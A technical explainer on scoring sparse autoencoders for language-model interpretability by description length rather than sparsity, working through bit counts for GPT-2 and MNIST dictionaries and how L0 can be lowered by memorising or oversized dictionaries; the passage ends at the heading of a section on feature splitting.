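# Scoring sparse autoencoders by description length, and how sparsity scores are gamed

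## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its description length is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger network represents. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a large learned vocabulary, and researchers hope that a person can understand each item by itself. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by analyzing their internal workings.

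Most papers judge an SAE by how few items it uses at a time and how closely their sum matches the original list. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed scoring it by how many bits a sender would need to transmit the lists to somebody else using the SAE, with fewer bits being better. The two ways of scoring often agree, since a sum with fewer items usually takes fewer bits to send. They can disagree when training lowers the number of active items in a way that makes the vocabulary worse, and SAE researchers have catalogued several ways this happens.

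### From an activation to latents and back

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces an *activation vector*, a list of numbers that later layers use. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a common test case, the vector has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret, and the usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than the vector has entries, so each property corresponds to a direction (a pattern across all 768 entries), and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once. A property represented this way is called a *feature*, and one feature might be that the text is in French. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the sparse autoencoder (SAE)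 as a way of reversing superposition.

The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a code z of D numbers, where D is usually many times the length of x and nearly all the numbers are zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a standard version that looks like this, with simpler letters than theirs:

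z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

Training sets the matrices E and W and the vectors b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of z is a *latent*, and each latent has its own column in W, which is a direction in activation space. Decoding multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds the results. The D directions together are the *dictionary*, and D is its *width*. A latent is whatever training produced, so it may or may not match a feature of the network.

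These two equations don't make z sparse, so the training has to. The older method adds a penalty to the loss, which becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|. The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the code, and λ sets its weight relative to reconstruction error. The L1 norm stands in for the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. It is an imperfect substitute because it also penalises the strength of each active latent, which shrinks them all towards zero. The TopK rule, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013, avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero, so the SAE can be trained on reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

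### What L0 stands in for

The *L0* of an SAE is the average number of latents that are nonzero on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Under the TopK rule L0 is k, while under the L1 penalty one has to tune λ to get the desired L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 200 SAEs on eight kinds of test, gives 20 to 200 as the range people typically use.

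L0 means little without the *distortion*, the error that remains after reconstruction, because an SAE whose latents never fire has an L0 of zero. The simplest measure of distortion is the mean squared error between x and x̂, which Gao and colleagues divide by the error from always guessing the average activation. Another measure is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. Papers often report this as *loss recovered*. Setting the activation to zero increases the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. This makes reconstructions look better than they are, because setting an activation to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does better. The 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2 percent, yet with its reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained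 with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

Researchers want latents that people can understand, but neither L0 nor distortion measures that. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the latents against. Human ratings are slow and expensive. Ratings by another language model are cheaper, but training cannot follow the gradient of either kind of rating. Researchers therefore used sparsity as a proxy. There is a fair argument for this. If only a few features are present in any given piece of text, a faithful decomposition ought to be sparse, and a sum of 50 parts is easier to read than a sum of 5,000. In practice, sparsity worked well enough that good reconstruction at low L0 became the main standard for judging new SAE designs.

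A stand-in can be *gamed*, meaning that training improves the score without serving its purpose. This takes no intent, because gradient descent makes whatever weight changes lower the loss. If L0 can fall without the latents becoming any more understandable, it may well fall that way. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* calls one case of this "Goodharting the sparsity criterion", after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case in a footnote, where an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it.

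Less extreme cases matter more in practice because SAEs are never infinitely wide. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, do slightly worse than rival designs on sparsity (L0) and reconstruction error (distortion), but much better on tests of whether separate concepts get separate latents. A researcher who looked only at L0 and distortion would have rejected the better design. Karvonen and colleagues still consider a good trade-off between the two necessary, but not sufficient.

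### A sender, a receiver and a tolerance

Ayonrinde and colleagues start from a different picture. Suppose that someone holds the activation vectors of a language model for a large body of text and wants a friend to have them too. Small errors are acceptable, up to a tolerance ε, which one can set either on the reconstruction error or on the change in the model's loss. The sender runs the encoder on each activation and transmits the code z. The sender also transmits the decoder, so that the friend can turn the codes back into approximate activations. This is a *two-part code*, and Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it to sending a program's source code along with the compiler that makes it run. The *description length* of the activations is the total number of bits:

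description length = bits for the codes + bits for the decoder

The best SAE is the one with the smallest total among those whose loss stays below ε. The total excludes the encoder because only the sender uses it, so a complicated rule for when latents fire adds nothing to the description length as long as the resulting codes are short.

The sender must also transmit the decoder, but only once, whereas every token needs its own code. The forum version therefore spreads the decoder's length over all the data and then drops it. A dictionary of 25,000 directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space holds 19.2 million numbers, which take about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. That adds a noticeable 134 bits per token over a million tokens, but only about a tenth of a bit over a billion. SAE training sets for language models tend to be large (Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their biggest),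 so the omission rarely matters there, though it could for a small dataset or a very large dictionary.

Short messages alone do not make good explanations. A zip file is short and nobody can read it. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder could likewise squeeze activations into fewer bits than an SAE does, but the meaning of each number in its code would depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule such codes out with a second requirement, *independent additivity*. An explanation e has this property if

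e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

so that understanding the latents one by one amounts to understanding them together. In ordinary language the adding is just stringing words together: "big" and "blue" and "bouncy" and "ball" make a big blue bouncy ball. The reason for the requirement is the limit of human working memory. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and if the meaning of a latent changed with its company, nobody could get through them. An SAE with a linear decoder satisfies the requirement, at least as far as reconstruction goes, because its output is already a sum with one term per latent. So do some less familiar designs. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow dictionaries in the shape of trees, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is.

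Ayonrinde and colleagues also conclude from additivity that the description length of a set of latents should be the sum of the lengths for each latent. This is a *separate code*, which sends every latent as though it were independent of the rest. A *joint code* instead uses the dependence between latents. If two latents nearly always fire together, a joint code can send both in little more than the bits needed for one. Additivity is weak support for a separate code, though, because a linear decoder adds up its directions in the same way however the latents were sent. One could compress the message jointly and still interpret each latent alone after unpacking it. Ayonrinde and colleagues make such an exception for their trees, where the bits for a child latent count only when the parent is active. It seems fairer to treat the separate code as a choice that keeps the accounting simple but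 overstates the description length of dictionaries whose latents depend on one another.

### Two formulas for the length of a code

For a quick estimate Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper bound on the bits per token:

description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Each active latent is described by a label that identifies it and a number that gives its strength. Identifying one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits (three bits for one out of eight, for instance), and the number takes B bits, where B is its precision. The bits for the labels make up the *presence cost*, and the bits for the numbers make up the *magnitude cost*. Inactive latents add no bits, so a code with 25,000 coordinates can take fewer bits to send than a vector with 768.

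The bound requires no knowledge of how the latents behave, so it treats them all alike. A latent that fires on every tenth token gets as long a label as one that fires once in a million, and each magnitude gets B bits even if the latent only ever takes two values. The bound also grows with width, which L0 ignores, but it grows slowly. Doubling D adds one bit per active latent. At an L0 of 65 and a width of 25,000, doubling the width lowers the bound once it brings L0 down to 62.

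The more exact formula uses *entropy*, the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for a quantity with known probabilities. One rounds the values of each latent into bins, zero being one of them, and counts how often the latent i lands in each bin a. With those frequencies written as pᵢ(a), the description length per token is

H = −Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a)

A latent that is either on or off and fires on 1 percent of tokens contributes about 0.08 bits per token, most of which comes from the few tokens where it fires. A commenter on the forum version suggested rounding latents that act as switches more coarsely than those whose exact strength matters. The reply was that entropy already accounts for most of this, since a latent with two values needs at most one bit however fine the rounding is. Ayonrinde and colleagues use one rounding precision for all latents and coarsen it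 until the reconstruction gets noticeably worse. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, they ended up at roughly 5 bits.

The entropy formula assumes that sender and receiver both know the frequencies beforehand, and it leaves out the bits needed to send them. It also adds up the latents separately, ignoring any dependence between them or between neighbouring tokens. If a passage is in French, for example, a latent for French will probably fire on many consecutive tokens, and a more efficient code would record that only once. H therefore measures the SAE together with a particular way of coding it, so a comparison between two SAEs is sound only if both use the same code and the same tolerance.

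### GPT-2 worked through

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of Joseph Bloom's publicly released SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which have an L0 of 65 and a width of about 25,000. They assume 8-bit magnitudes but drop the sign bit, since the latents are never negative, which leaves B = 7. As log₂ 25,000 is about 14.6, the bound gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activation at the same precision takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. On these figures, the SAE cuts the message to about a quarter of its raw length.

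Both sides of the comparison need correcting. Raw activations can be negative, so each one needs its sign bit back, which makes the raw figure 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. A larger problem is that the SAE loses information, while the raw code loses only a little to rounding. Bloom's SAEs explain 93 percent of the variance in the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this loss and call the comparison slightly unfair.

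If the receiver accepts an error of 7 percent of the variance, the code for the raw activation should be allowed the same error. According to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with codes that allow errors, an ideal code for 768 numbers with that much error needs at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits, whatever the numbers look like. Real activations have a good deal of structure, so the true figure is probably lower. An ideal code would be useless for interpretation, because it mixes everything together. But the 1,470-bit limit suggests that the gap between the dictionary's 1,405 bits and the raw code's 5,376 comes mostly from the error tolerance and the raw code's inefficiency, and that the example is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the structure of GPT-2's activations.

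The SAE's own figure is also too high, because the bound counts the bits needed to list the 65 active latents in a particular order. The decoder adds their directions together, so the order doesn't affect the result. There are 65! ways to order 65 labels, so the list uses log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits, on information the receiver doesn't need. Sending the active latents as an unordered set takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 65 items from 25,000. This reduces the bits needed to identify the active latents from about 950 to just under 648, and the total to about 1,100.

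The entropy formula avoids the same waste automatically. If all 25,000 latents fired equally often, each would be active on 0.26 percent of tokens, and their on-off entropies would total about 652 bits. Real latents differ widely in how often they fire, which can only lower the total.

| Way of sending one token | Which latents are active | How strongly | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list of active latents (the bound) | 950 | 455 | 1,405 |
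| Unordered set of active latents | about 648 | 455 | about 1,100 |
| Entropy, all latents equally frequent | about 652 | 455 | about 1,100 |
| Raw activation, 7 bits per entry | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |

The correction affects comparisons between SAEs because it does not shrink every SAE's total by the same proportion. The number of bits wasted per active latent grows with L0, from about 3 at an L0 of 20 to 4.6 at 65 and 6.2 at 200. The simple bound therefore overstates the description length of denser dictionaries more, and ranking by it favours sparse, wide ones, a bias that description length is supposed to limit. The entropy formula or the unordered count is safer for choosing between SAEs.

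### Where the idea comes from

The preference for short messages comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces it to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 work and states that the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of that data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A string that repeats 0001 has a very short description, consisting of the rule and the number of repeats. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A string with four times as many zeros as ones, but no other pattern, falls in between. Any regularity can be used to shorten the description, so the amount of shortening measures how much regularity one has found.

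In its simplest form, the principle is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where D is the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data with its help. A curve through every point on a graph fits perfectly but takes many bits to describe, while a straight line takes few but leaves large errors to encode. The sum is usually smallest for something in between. For an SAE, the decoder serves as the hypothesis.

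Grünwald also warns that any hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the method risks becoming arbitrary without a principled way to choose the code. The choice of code for an SAE's decoder matters little when there are enough tokens, because the decoder then takes up almost none of the message. But the code for the latents is still arbitrary, and the choice between an ordered and an unordered list alone changed the GPT-2 figure by a fifth.

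Ramírez and Sapiro applied MDL to learned dictionaries long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They cut images into small patches and wrote each one as a sparse sum of learned patterns. At the time, people set the sparsity and the dictionary size by trial and error, and Ramírez and Sapiro wanted to choose both from the data. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011, journal version 2012) adds up the bits for the reconstruction error, the coefficients and the dictionary. It splits the coefficients into presence, sign and magnitude. For presence it uses the unordered count from the table above, plus log₂ D bits to encode how many coefficients are active. In the GPT-2 example that would add about 15 bits, and under a TopK rule it is unnecessary because the receiver already knows k.

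A code must also be shorter than a trivial description of the data. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010) reports natural images at 4.08 bits per pixel with a dictionary of 250 patterns, whereas ordinary digital images use 8 bits for each pixel value.

Ramírez and Sapiro differ from Ayonrinde and colleagues mainly in how they treat error. They transmit it, so the receiver can rebuild the image exactly. A dictionary that reconstructs badly needs more bits for the error, so dictionaries with different errors can be compared on a single scale. Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerance and send nothing about the error, so they must train SAEs to the same distortion before comparing them. This is less convenient, but it avoids encoding digits that may not matter. A pixel takes one of 256 values, so exact reconstruction has a clear meaning,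 but an activation is a floating-point number, and nobody knows how many of its digits affect what the network does. If all of them were transmitted, most of the message could be noise.

### Three quantities called "rate"

In information theory, the *rate* is the number of bits used to encode a message, and a plot of rate against distortion shows how much each further bit reduces the distortion. Recent papers on SAEs use the word for different quantities. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses it for L0 and does not count the decoder's parameters. Bereska and colleagues use it for the average L1 norm of the code. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the bits for the code, the remaining error at a chosen distortion, and the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits spread over the tokens. This makes its total closer to that of Ramírez and Sapiro than to that of Ayonrinde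 and colleagues.

Neither L0 nor the L1 norm determines an SAE's description length. An SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 has the same L0 as one with 65 out of 16 million, but identifying the active latents takes about 648 bits in the first and about 1,250 in the second. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every latent activation halves the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction or the information in the code. For this reason, SAEs with an L1 penalty normally keep their decoder directions at a fixed length, and comparing two SAEs' L1 norms makes sense only if both do.

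## Dictionaries that are too large, and choosing the size by description length

The easiest way to lower L0 is to make the dictionary larger. With more directions to choose from, a few are more likely to add up to something close to a given activation. The limit is the useless SAE from Gao and colleagues' footnote, which has one active latent per input. On a finite dataset, a finite dictionary can reach this limit by holding a copy of every activation. No latent then represents anything that two pieces of text have in common, yet no SAE could score better on L0 and distortion.

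Nobody trains an SAE that large, but every increase in width moves closer to that size. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that researchers can use description length to decide where to stop, since a larger dictionary needs longer labels. Their argument is broadly right, but it depends more than they acknowledge on either counting the bits for the dictionary itself or measuring the error on new data.

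### The memorising dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues work out the limit case for GPT-2, a dictionary with one latent for each possible passage. Bloom trained his SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible passages. Labelling each latent therefore takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits per token, about ten times the 1,405 bits of Bloom's SAE.

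That total does not follow from their bound, L0 × (B + log₂ D). With an L0 of 1 and 7 bits for the strength, the bound gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. A reader of the forum version also arrived at 1,999 and asked where the rest came from. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they had multiplied by 7 to account for the bits in a number, but the bound adds those bits, because the sender states the label only once. They also noted that 1,999 is still more than 1,405. Their conclusion therefore still holds, but the memorising dictionary needs 1.4 times as many bits, not 10 times.

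Even this smaller margin is not very secure. The label is the passage itself, written out at 15.6 bits per token, a rate that treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including gibberish. English is far more predictable, so a code that used this predictability could shorten the labels a great deal, perhaps to below 1,405 bits. The SAE's labels would get shorter too, because some of its latents fire much more often than others, and nobody has worked out which set of labels would shrink more.

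A more realistic version has one latent for each token in an actual dataset. With a billion tokens, a label takes log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits, and the strength takes another 7. At 37 bits per token, this dictionary's codes are 38 times shorter than those of Bloom's SAE. A description length that counts only the bits for the codes therefore favours memorising, just as L0 does.

Counting the bits for the dictionary reverses the result. Each token in the data has its own direction, with 768 entries of 7 bits each, so the dictionary takes 5,376 bits per token however much data there is. Sending this dictionary amounts to sending the raw activations, and the sender must also send an index for each token.

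| Dictionary, for a billion tokens of data | Latents | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAE | 25,000 | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| One latent per stored token | 1 billion | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |
| One latent per possible passage | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 | astronomical | astronomical |

Testing on new text also exposes the memorising dictionary, which can reconstruct a new activation only if a stored one is close by. It sends 37 bits per token, so it could match the accuracy of Bloom's SAE on new text only if 37 bits were enough to describe a GPT-2 activation to within 7 percent of the variance. That seems very unlikely, since the SAE uses over 1,000 bits. Even if 100 bits were enough, a dictionary with an L0 of 1 would need at least 2⁹³ latents, or about 10²⁸. This test doesn't depend on description length, however, because a researcher who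 scores SAEs by L0 can also measure the error on new text. Description length adds the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave those bits out.

### When the dictionary's bits can be left out

The description length leaves out the decoder because the sender transmits it only once. With enough data, the decoder's contribution is negligible for an SAE whose width is fixed in advance. This argument fails for dictionaries that grow with the data, such as the memorising dictionary, which grows at the same rate as the data.

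Omitting the dictionary from the description length is harmless for the SAEs that people actually train. A GPT-2 dictionary with D latents takes D × 5,376 bits, so over a billion tokens it needs about 186,000 latents to reach one bit per token. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so their dictionaries take somewhat more bits per token. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 numbers per activation, using about 400 million tokens (*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*). At 7 bits per number, that dictionary takes about 9 bits per token. With an L0 of 32, the codes take up to 768 bits per token, so the dictionary adds about 1 percent.

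In this range, only the labels hold width back. According to the bound, lowering L0 by one is worth it as long as the width grows by a factor of less than

2^((B + log₂ D) / (L0 − 1))

For Bloom's SAE, reducing the number of active latents from 65 to 64 justifies a dictionary 1.26 times as large. Removing one active latent from the same dictionary would justify a factor of 2.2 at an L0 of 20, and 42 at an L0 of 5. The labels therefore limit dictionary growth well at ordinary L0 but poorly at very low L0, where dictionaries begin to memorise.

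A made-up example shows how weak the restraint can become. Suppose that each drawing consists of four strokes out of a possible 64, that all sets of four are equally common, and that each stroke has its own strength, which takes 5 bits. A dictionary of 64 strokes needs about 19 bits to identify the set of strokes (log₂ of the number of possible sets) and 20 bits for their strengths, or 39 bits in total. Another dictionary could have one latent for every combination of four strokes and their relative strengths, about 21 billion latents. Identifying the latent takes 34 bits and the overall strength takes 5, so the total is also 39. Both dictionaries reconstruct new drawings equally well, so neither code length nor error on new data distinguishes them. The larger dictionary scores better on L0, which falls from four to one. The smaller one scores better only when the bits needed to describe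 the dictionary itself are counted.

In practice, nobody could learn 21 billion latents from a dataset of ordinary size, which may be why omitting the term has caused so little trouble. But the term takes one multiplication to compute, so there is little reason to omit it when choosing a dictionary size.

### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test their method for choosing a size on a language model. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and trained the SAEs on the images. Their procedure has five steps:

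1. Set the largest error to accept. With a small dataset, measure it on test data that the training has not used.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and levels of sparsity that all stay within this error.
3. Round the values of the latents as coarsely as the error allows.
4. Compute each SAE's description length with the entropy formula.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest one.

For MNIST they set the mean squared error on test images at 0.0150. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of the TopK rule that keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so a complicated image can have more active latents than a simple one. Training usually ran for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the test error levelled off, or stopped early if the SAE began to overfit. Rounding to about 5 bits per nonzero value changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it varied between SAEs.

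Narrow dictionaries needed many active latents to reach the target error. Their description length rose linearly with L0, which suggests that most of the bits went to encoding activation strengths. The latents looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In the densest SAEs, they began to look like the output of principal component analysis, which describes every image with the same few broad patterns.

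Very wide dictionaries had few active latents but long descriptions, because specifying which latents were active took more bits. The latents in these dictionaries looked like whole digits, close to copies of images in the dataset. They were also noisy, because the widest SAEs overfitted and their training had to be stopped early.

An intermediate dictionary size gave the shortest description. Its latents looked like longer strokes that several digits could share, and most people would say that handwritten digits consist of strokes. Choosing by L0 would have led to whole digits instead. This is the best direct evidence that description length can pick out a sensible size where L0 cannot, but it is quite informal, since it rests on people's judgement of a sample of latents from each SAE.

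The result depends partly on measuring the error on test images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a dictionary that memorised all of them would need about 16 bits to label each image and at most 5 bits for the strength. An SAE with just two active latents out of 1,000 takes about 30 bits by the bound. Ayonrinde and colleagues left out the dictionary's bits, so if they had measured the error on the training images, the memorising dictionary would probably have scored best.

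The result also depends on the error tolerance. In a footnote, Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that they cannot always rule out trivial solutions, since this depends on the dataset and the error allowed. In an extreme case, if the average image of each digit were accurate enough, ten latents with an L0 of 1 would be sufficient. Each image would take just over 3 bits, plus the bits for the latent's strength, and latents for whole digits would give a shorter description than latents for strokes. A commenter asked whether one SAE might be better at a coarse tolerance and another at a fine one. The reply was that this seemed likely, at least when all latents use the same precision, but that nobody had tested it rigorously. If so, the best dictionary size for a dataset depends on the error allowed, and the MNIST experiment covers only one level of error.

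The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a range of SAEs to the same error and keeping only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss so that a single run could find the right trade-off, but they leave this to later work.

Related work on dictionary learning has added a penalty for dictionary size to the loss. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) trains a dictionary with a loss of three terms: the reconstruction error, the L1 norm of the codes, and the sum over latents of each latent's largest value anywhere in the data. A latent that fires for one data point adds as much to the last term as one that fires equally strongly for thousands, so the term favours latents shared by many data points over latents that memorise single ones. The paper interprets the three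 terms as code lengths for the error, the codes and the dictionary. The match is loose, because the last term depends on how strongly a latent fires, while the number of bits needed to store its direction does not.

*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) tested a similar penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. It gave better reconstructions than an L1 penalty alone, with sparser codes that used less of the dictionary. The paper infers a shorter description from the smaller number of directions in use, which is plausible but is not a direct count of the bits.

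### The "bounce" at the right number of features

The idea of choosing a dictionary's size by its information content is slightly older than the MNIST experiment. It appears in "Features as the Simplest Factorization", a short note by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Researchers did not have a satisfactory definition of a feature, and they did not know how many latents a dictionary needed to find every feature without splitting any into parts. The note suggests that defining features as the simplest way of factoring the activations into sparse codes and a dictionary might solve both problems.

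Bricken and colleagues measured simplicity by sorting all the numbers in the codes into a histogram with 100 bins, doing the same for the dictionary, and adding up the bits needed to send both. Their total includes the dictionary, unlike the one Ayonrinde and colleagues later used, but it is cruder because it uses one histogram for all the latents. Latents that fire often are therefore encoded the same way as latents that fire rarely.

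They tested this on artificial data, generating sparse vectors with a known number of entries and projecting them randomly into 32 dimensions. They then trained dictionaries of different sizes with different sparsity penalties and plotted error against total information. The curves "bounced" when the dictionary size matched the true number of entries. Dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-off between error and information, and their directions matched the true ones most closely. The note adds that such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that the data contains real features.

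Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar minimum on MNIST, which is real data, but it is weaker evidence for real features than the note suggests. As the dictionary grows, one part of the description length tends to fall and another rises, so there can be a minimum whether or not the data has a true number of parts. On the artificial data, the right size was best along the whole trade-off between error and information, while on MNIST the minimum is known for only one level of error. Repeating the MNIST experiment at several error tolerances would be a better test, because it would show whether the best dictionary size stays the same.

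A language model would be harder still. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, then checked whether SAEs with as many latents as there were features recovered the true directions. With 3,072 features, all equally frequent, TopK SAEs did so almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). With 6,144 features the average fell to 0.81, and with 9,216 it fell to 0.23. So an SAE with the right number of latents can still learn the wrong ones. If that happens in a real model, the description length at the right size may be no better than at neighbouring sizes, and there may be no bounce even if the features are real.

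### Dead and duplicated latents

A dictionary can also be too large because training fails to use all of it. A *dead latent* never or almost never fires. Under ReLU, a latent whose input is negative receives no gradient, so if this happens on every token, training cannot make it fire again. TopK can have the same effect on latents that are never among the top k. A *duplicated latent* fires, but its direction is nearly the same as another latent's, so it adds almost nothing to what the dictionary can express.

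Choi and colleagues counted both for several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times the length of the activation vector. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and averaged the figures over three runs. The table gives the results at an L0 of about 32. MP-SAE (matching pursuit SAE) chooses its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what is left of the activation.

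| SAE | Width | Dead | Duplicated | Neither | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 6 | 161 | 95% | 87% |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 845 | 357 | 80% | 87% |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 7,243 | 366 | 38% | 86% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0 | 27 | 99% | 89% |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0 | 91 | 99% | 91% |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0 | 205 | 98% | 92% |
| MP-SAE | 3,072 | 0 | 517 | 83% | 98% |
| MP-SAE | 6,144 | 0 | 1,292 | 79% | 98% |
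| MP-SAE | 12,288 | 0 | 3,033 | 75% | 98% |

The widest ReLU dictionary has about 4,700 usable latents and the middle one about 4,900, so the second doubling of the width added no usable latents. The sparsity penalty also contributes to this. At an L0 of about 128, a ReLU dictionary of the same width (12,288 latents) has only 119 dead latents, because a weaker penalty silences fewer of them. TopK dictionaries have no dead latents at any of these widths, but their number of duplicates grows almost eightfold while the width quadruples.

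TopK does much worse in the experiments of Chaudhry and colleagues, who trained it without any of the usual remedies for dead latents, such as restarting them or giving them an extra term in the loss. On Pythia 70M, a very small language model, between 2 and 14 percent of 4,096 latents were dead. On Llama 3.1 8B, between 80 and 88 percent of 131,072 were dead, and at least two of the remaining directions were practically identical. The two cases differ in model and training as well as width, so they do not isolate the effect of width. But the Llama dictionaries had at most about 26,000 working latents, far fewer than their nominal width. Chaudhry and colleagues propose a different penalty that reduced the dead share on Llama to between 39 and 55 percent, but it also made reconstruction much less accurate. At an L0 of about 32, the variance explained fell from 51 to 20 percent. They suspect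 that some latents in such a large dictionary stay dead because 400 million tokens contain too few examples of what they might represent.

In their MNIST experiments, Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents began to rise at about the same width as the description length, but they did not test this systematically. Counting dead latents takes much less work than the full procedure, but the GPT-2 figures make it doubtful that the pattern holds generally. On the same model and at the same sparsity, dead latents accumulate between widths of 3,072 and 12,288 with ReLU and do not appear at all with TopK, so their number seems to depend more on the training method than on whether the dictionary is the right size.

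Dead latents add almost nothing to the description length, because they have zero entropy and the sender can leave them out of the dictionary. Only the simple bound counts them, because it uses the nominal width. For the widest ReLU dictionary in the table, counting only the live latents shortens each label by about 1.3 bits. Dead latents still waste computing time and make a dictionary look larger than it is.

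Duplicate latents increase description length, but only a little. Suppose a latent fires on 1 percent of tokens, and training replaces it with two identical ones that each fire on a random half of those tokens. L0 and the reconstruction stay exactly the same, but the entropy of which latents are active rises from 0.081 to 0.091 bits per token, or one extra bit each time either duplicate fires. If the 205 duplicates in the widest TopK dictionary fire about as often as its other latents, they add only about half a bit per token to a total of more than 500. Latents that are nearly parallel but that people label differently are a separate problem, which belongs with feature splitting.

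### Choosing a size for a language model

Nobody appears to have repeated the MNIST procedure on SAEs for a language model. The nearest published equivalent is the comparison in *Structuring Sparsity*, which covers several widths but uses a vision model. The compute required is a likely reason. Choi and colleagues kept to small models because training several methods at three widths, three sparsity levels and three random seeds was already demanding.

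Their results allow a rough comparison for GPT-2, with 7 bits per strength and the active latents sent as an unordered set. A TopK SAE with 3,072 latents needs an L0 of 64 to explain 92 percent of the variance, which takes about 890 bits per token. One with 12,288 latents explains as much at an L0 of 32 and takes about 540. At 94 percent, the figures are about 1,660 and 1,020. Sending the larger dictionary adds only about a tenth of a bit per token when spread over the 500 million training tokens. The widest of the three sizes therefore gives by far the shortest description, and if a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 can be too large, that happens somewhere beyond 12,288 latents.

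The result is reversed for the ReLU SAEs at an L0 of about 32. Widening the dictionary does not improve their reconstruction at all, so the narrowest dictionary has the shortest description length. It takes about 460 bits, while the widest takes between 470 and 510, depending on whether dead latents are counted. The model, layer and data are the same in both cases, so a size chosen this way is the best size for a particular training method, not the number of features in GPT-2.

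The MP-SAE results are a harder case for description length. At a width of 12,288 and an L0 of 128, every SAE's code takes about 1,900 bits by this count. With those bits, the MP-SAE explains 99 percent of the variance and the TopK SAE 95 percent, so the MP-SAE ranks first by both L0 and description length. Yet a quarter of its latents are duplicates. If these account for a quarter of all firings, and each of those firings takes one extra bit, they add about 32 bits, far too few to change the ranking. Choi and colleagues also tested how well the single best latent could answer each of 113 yes-or-no questions about text. On GPT-2, the MP-SAE averaged 0.67 and all the other SAEs scored 0.74 or 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

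## Splitting one feature into many latents

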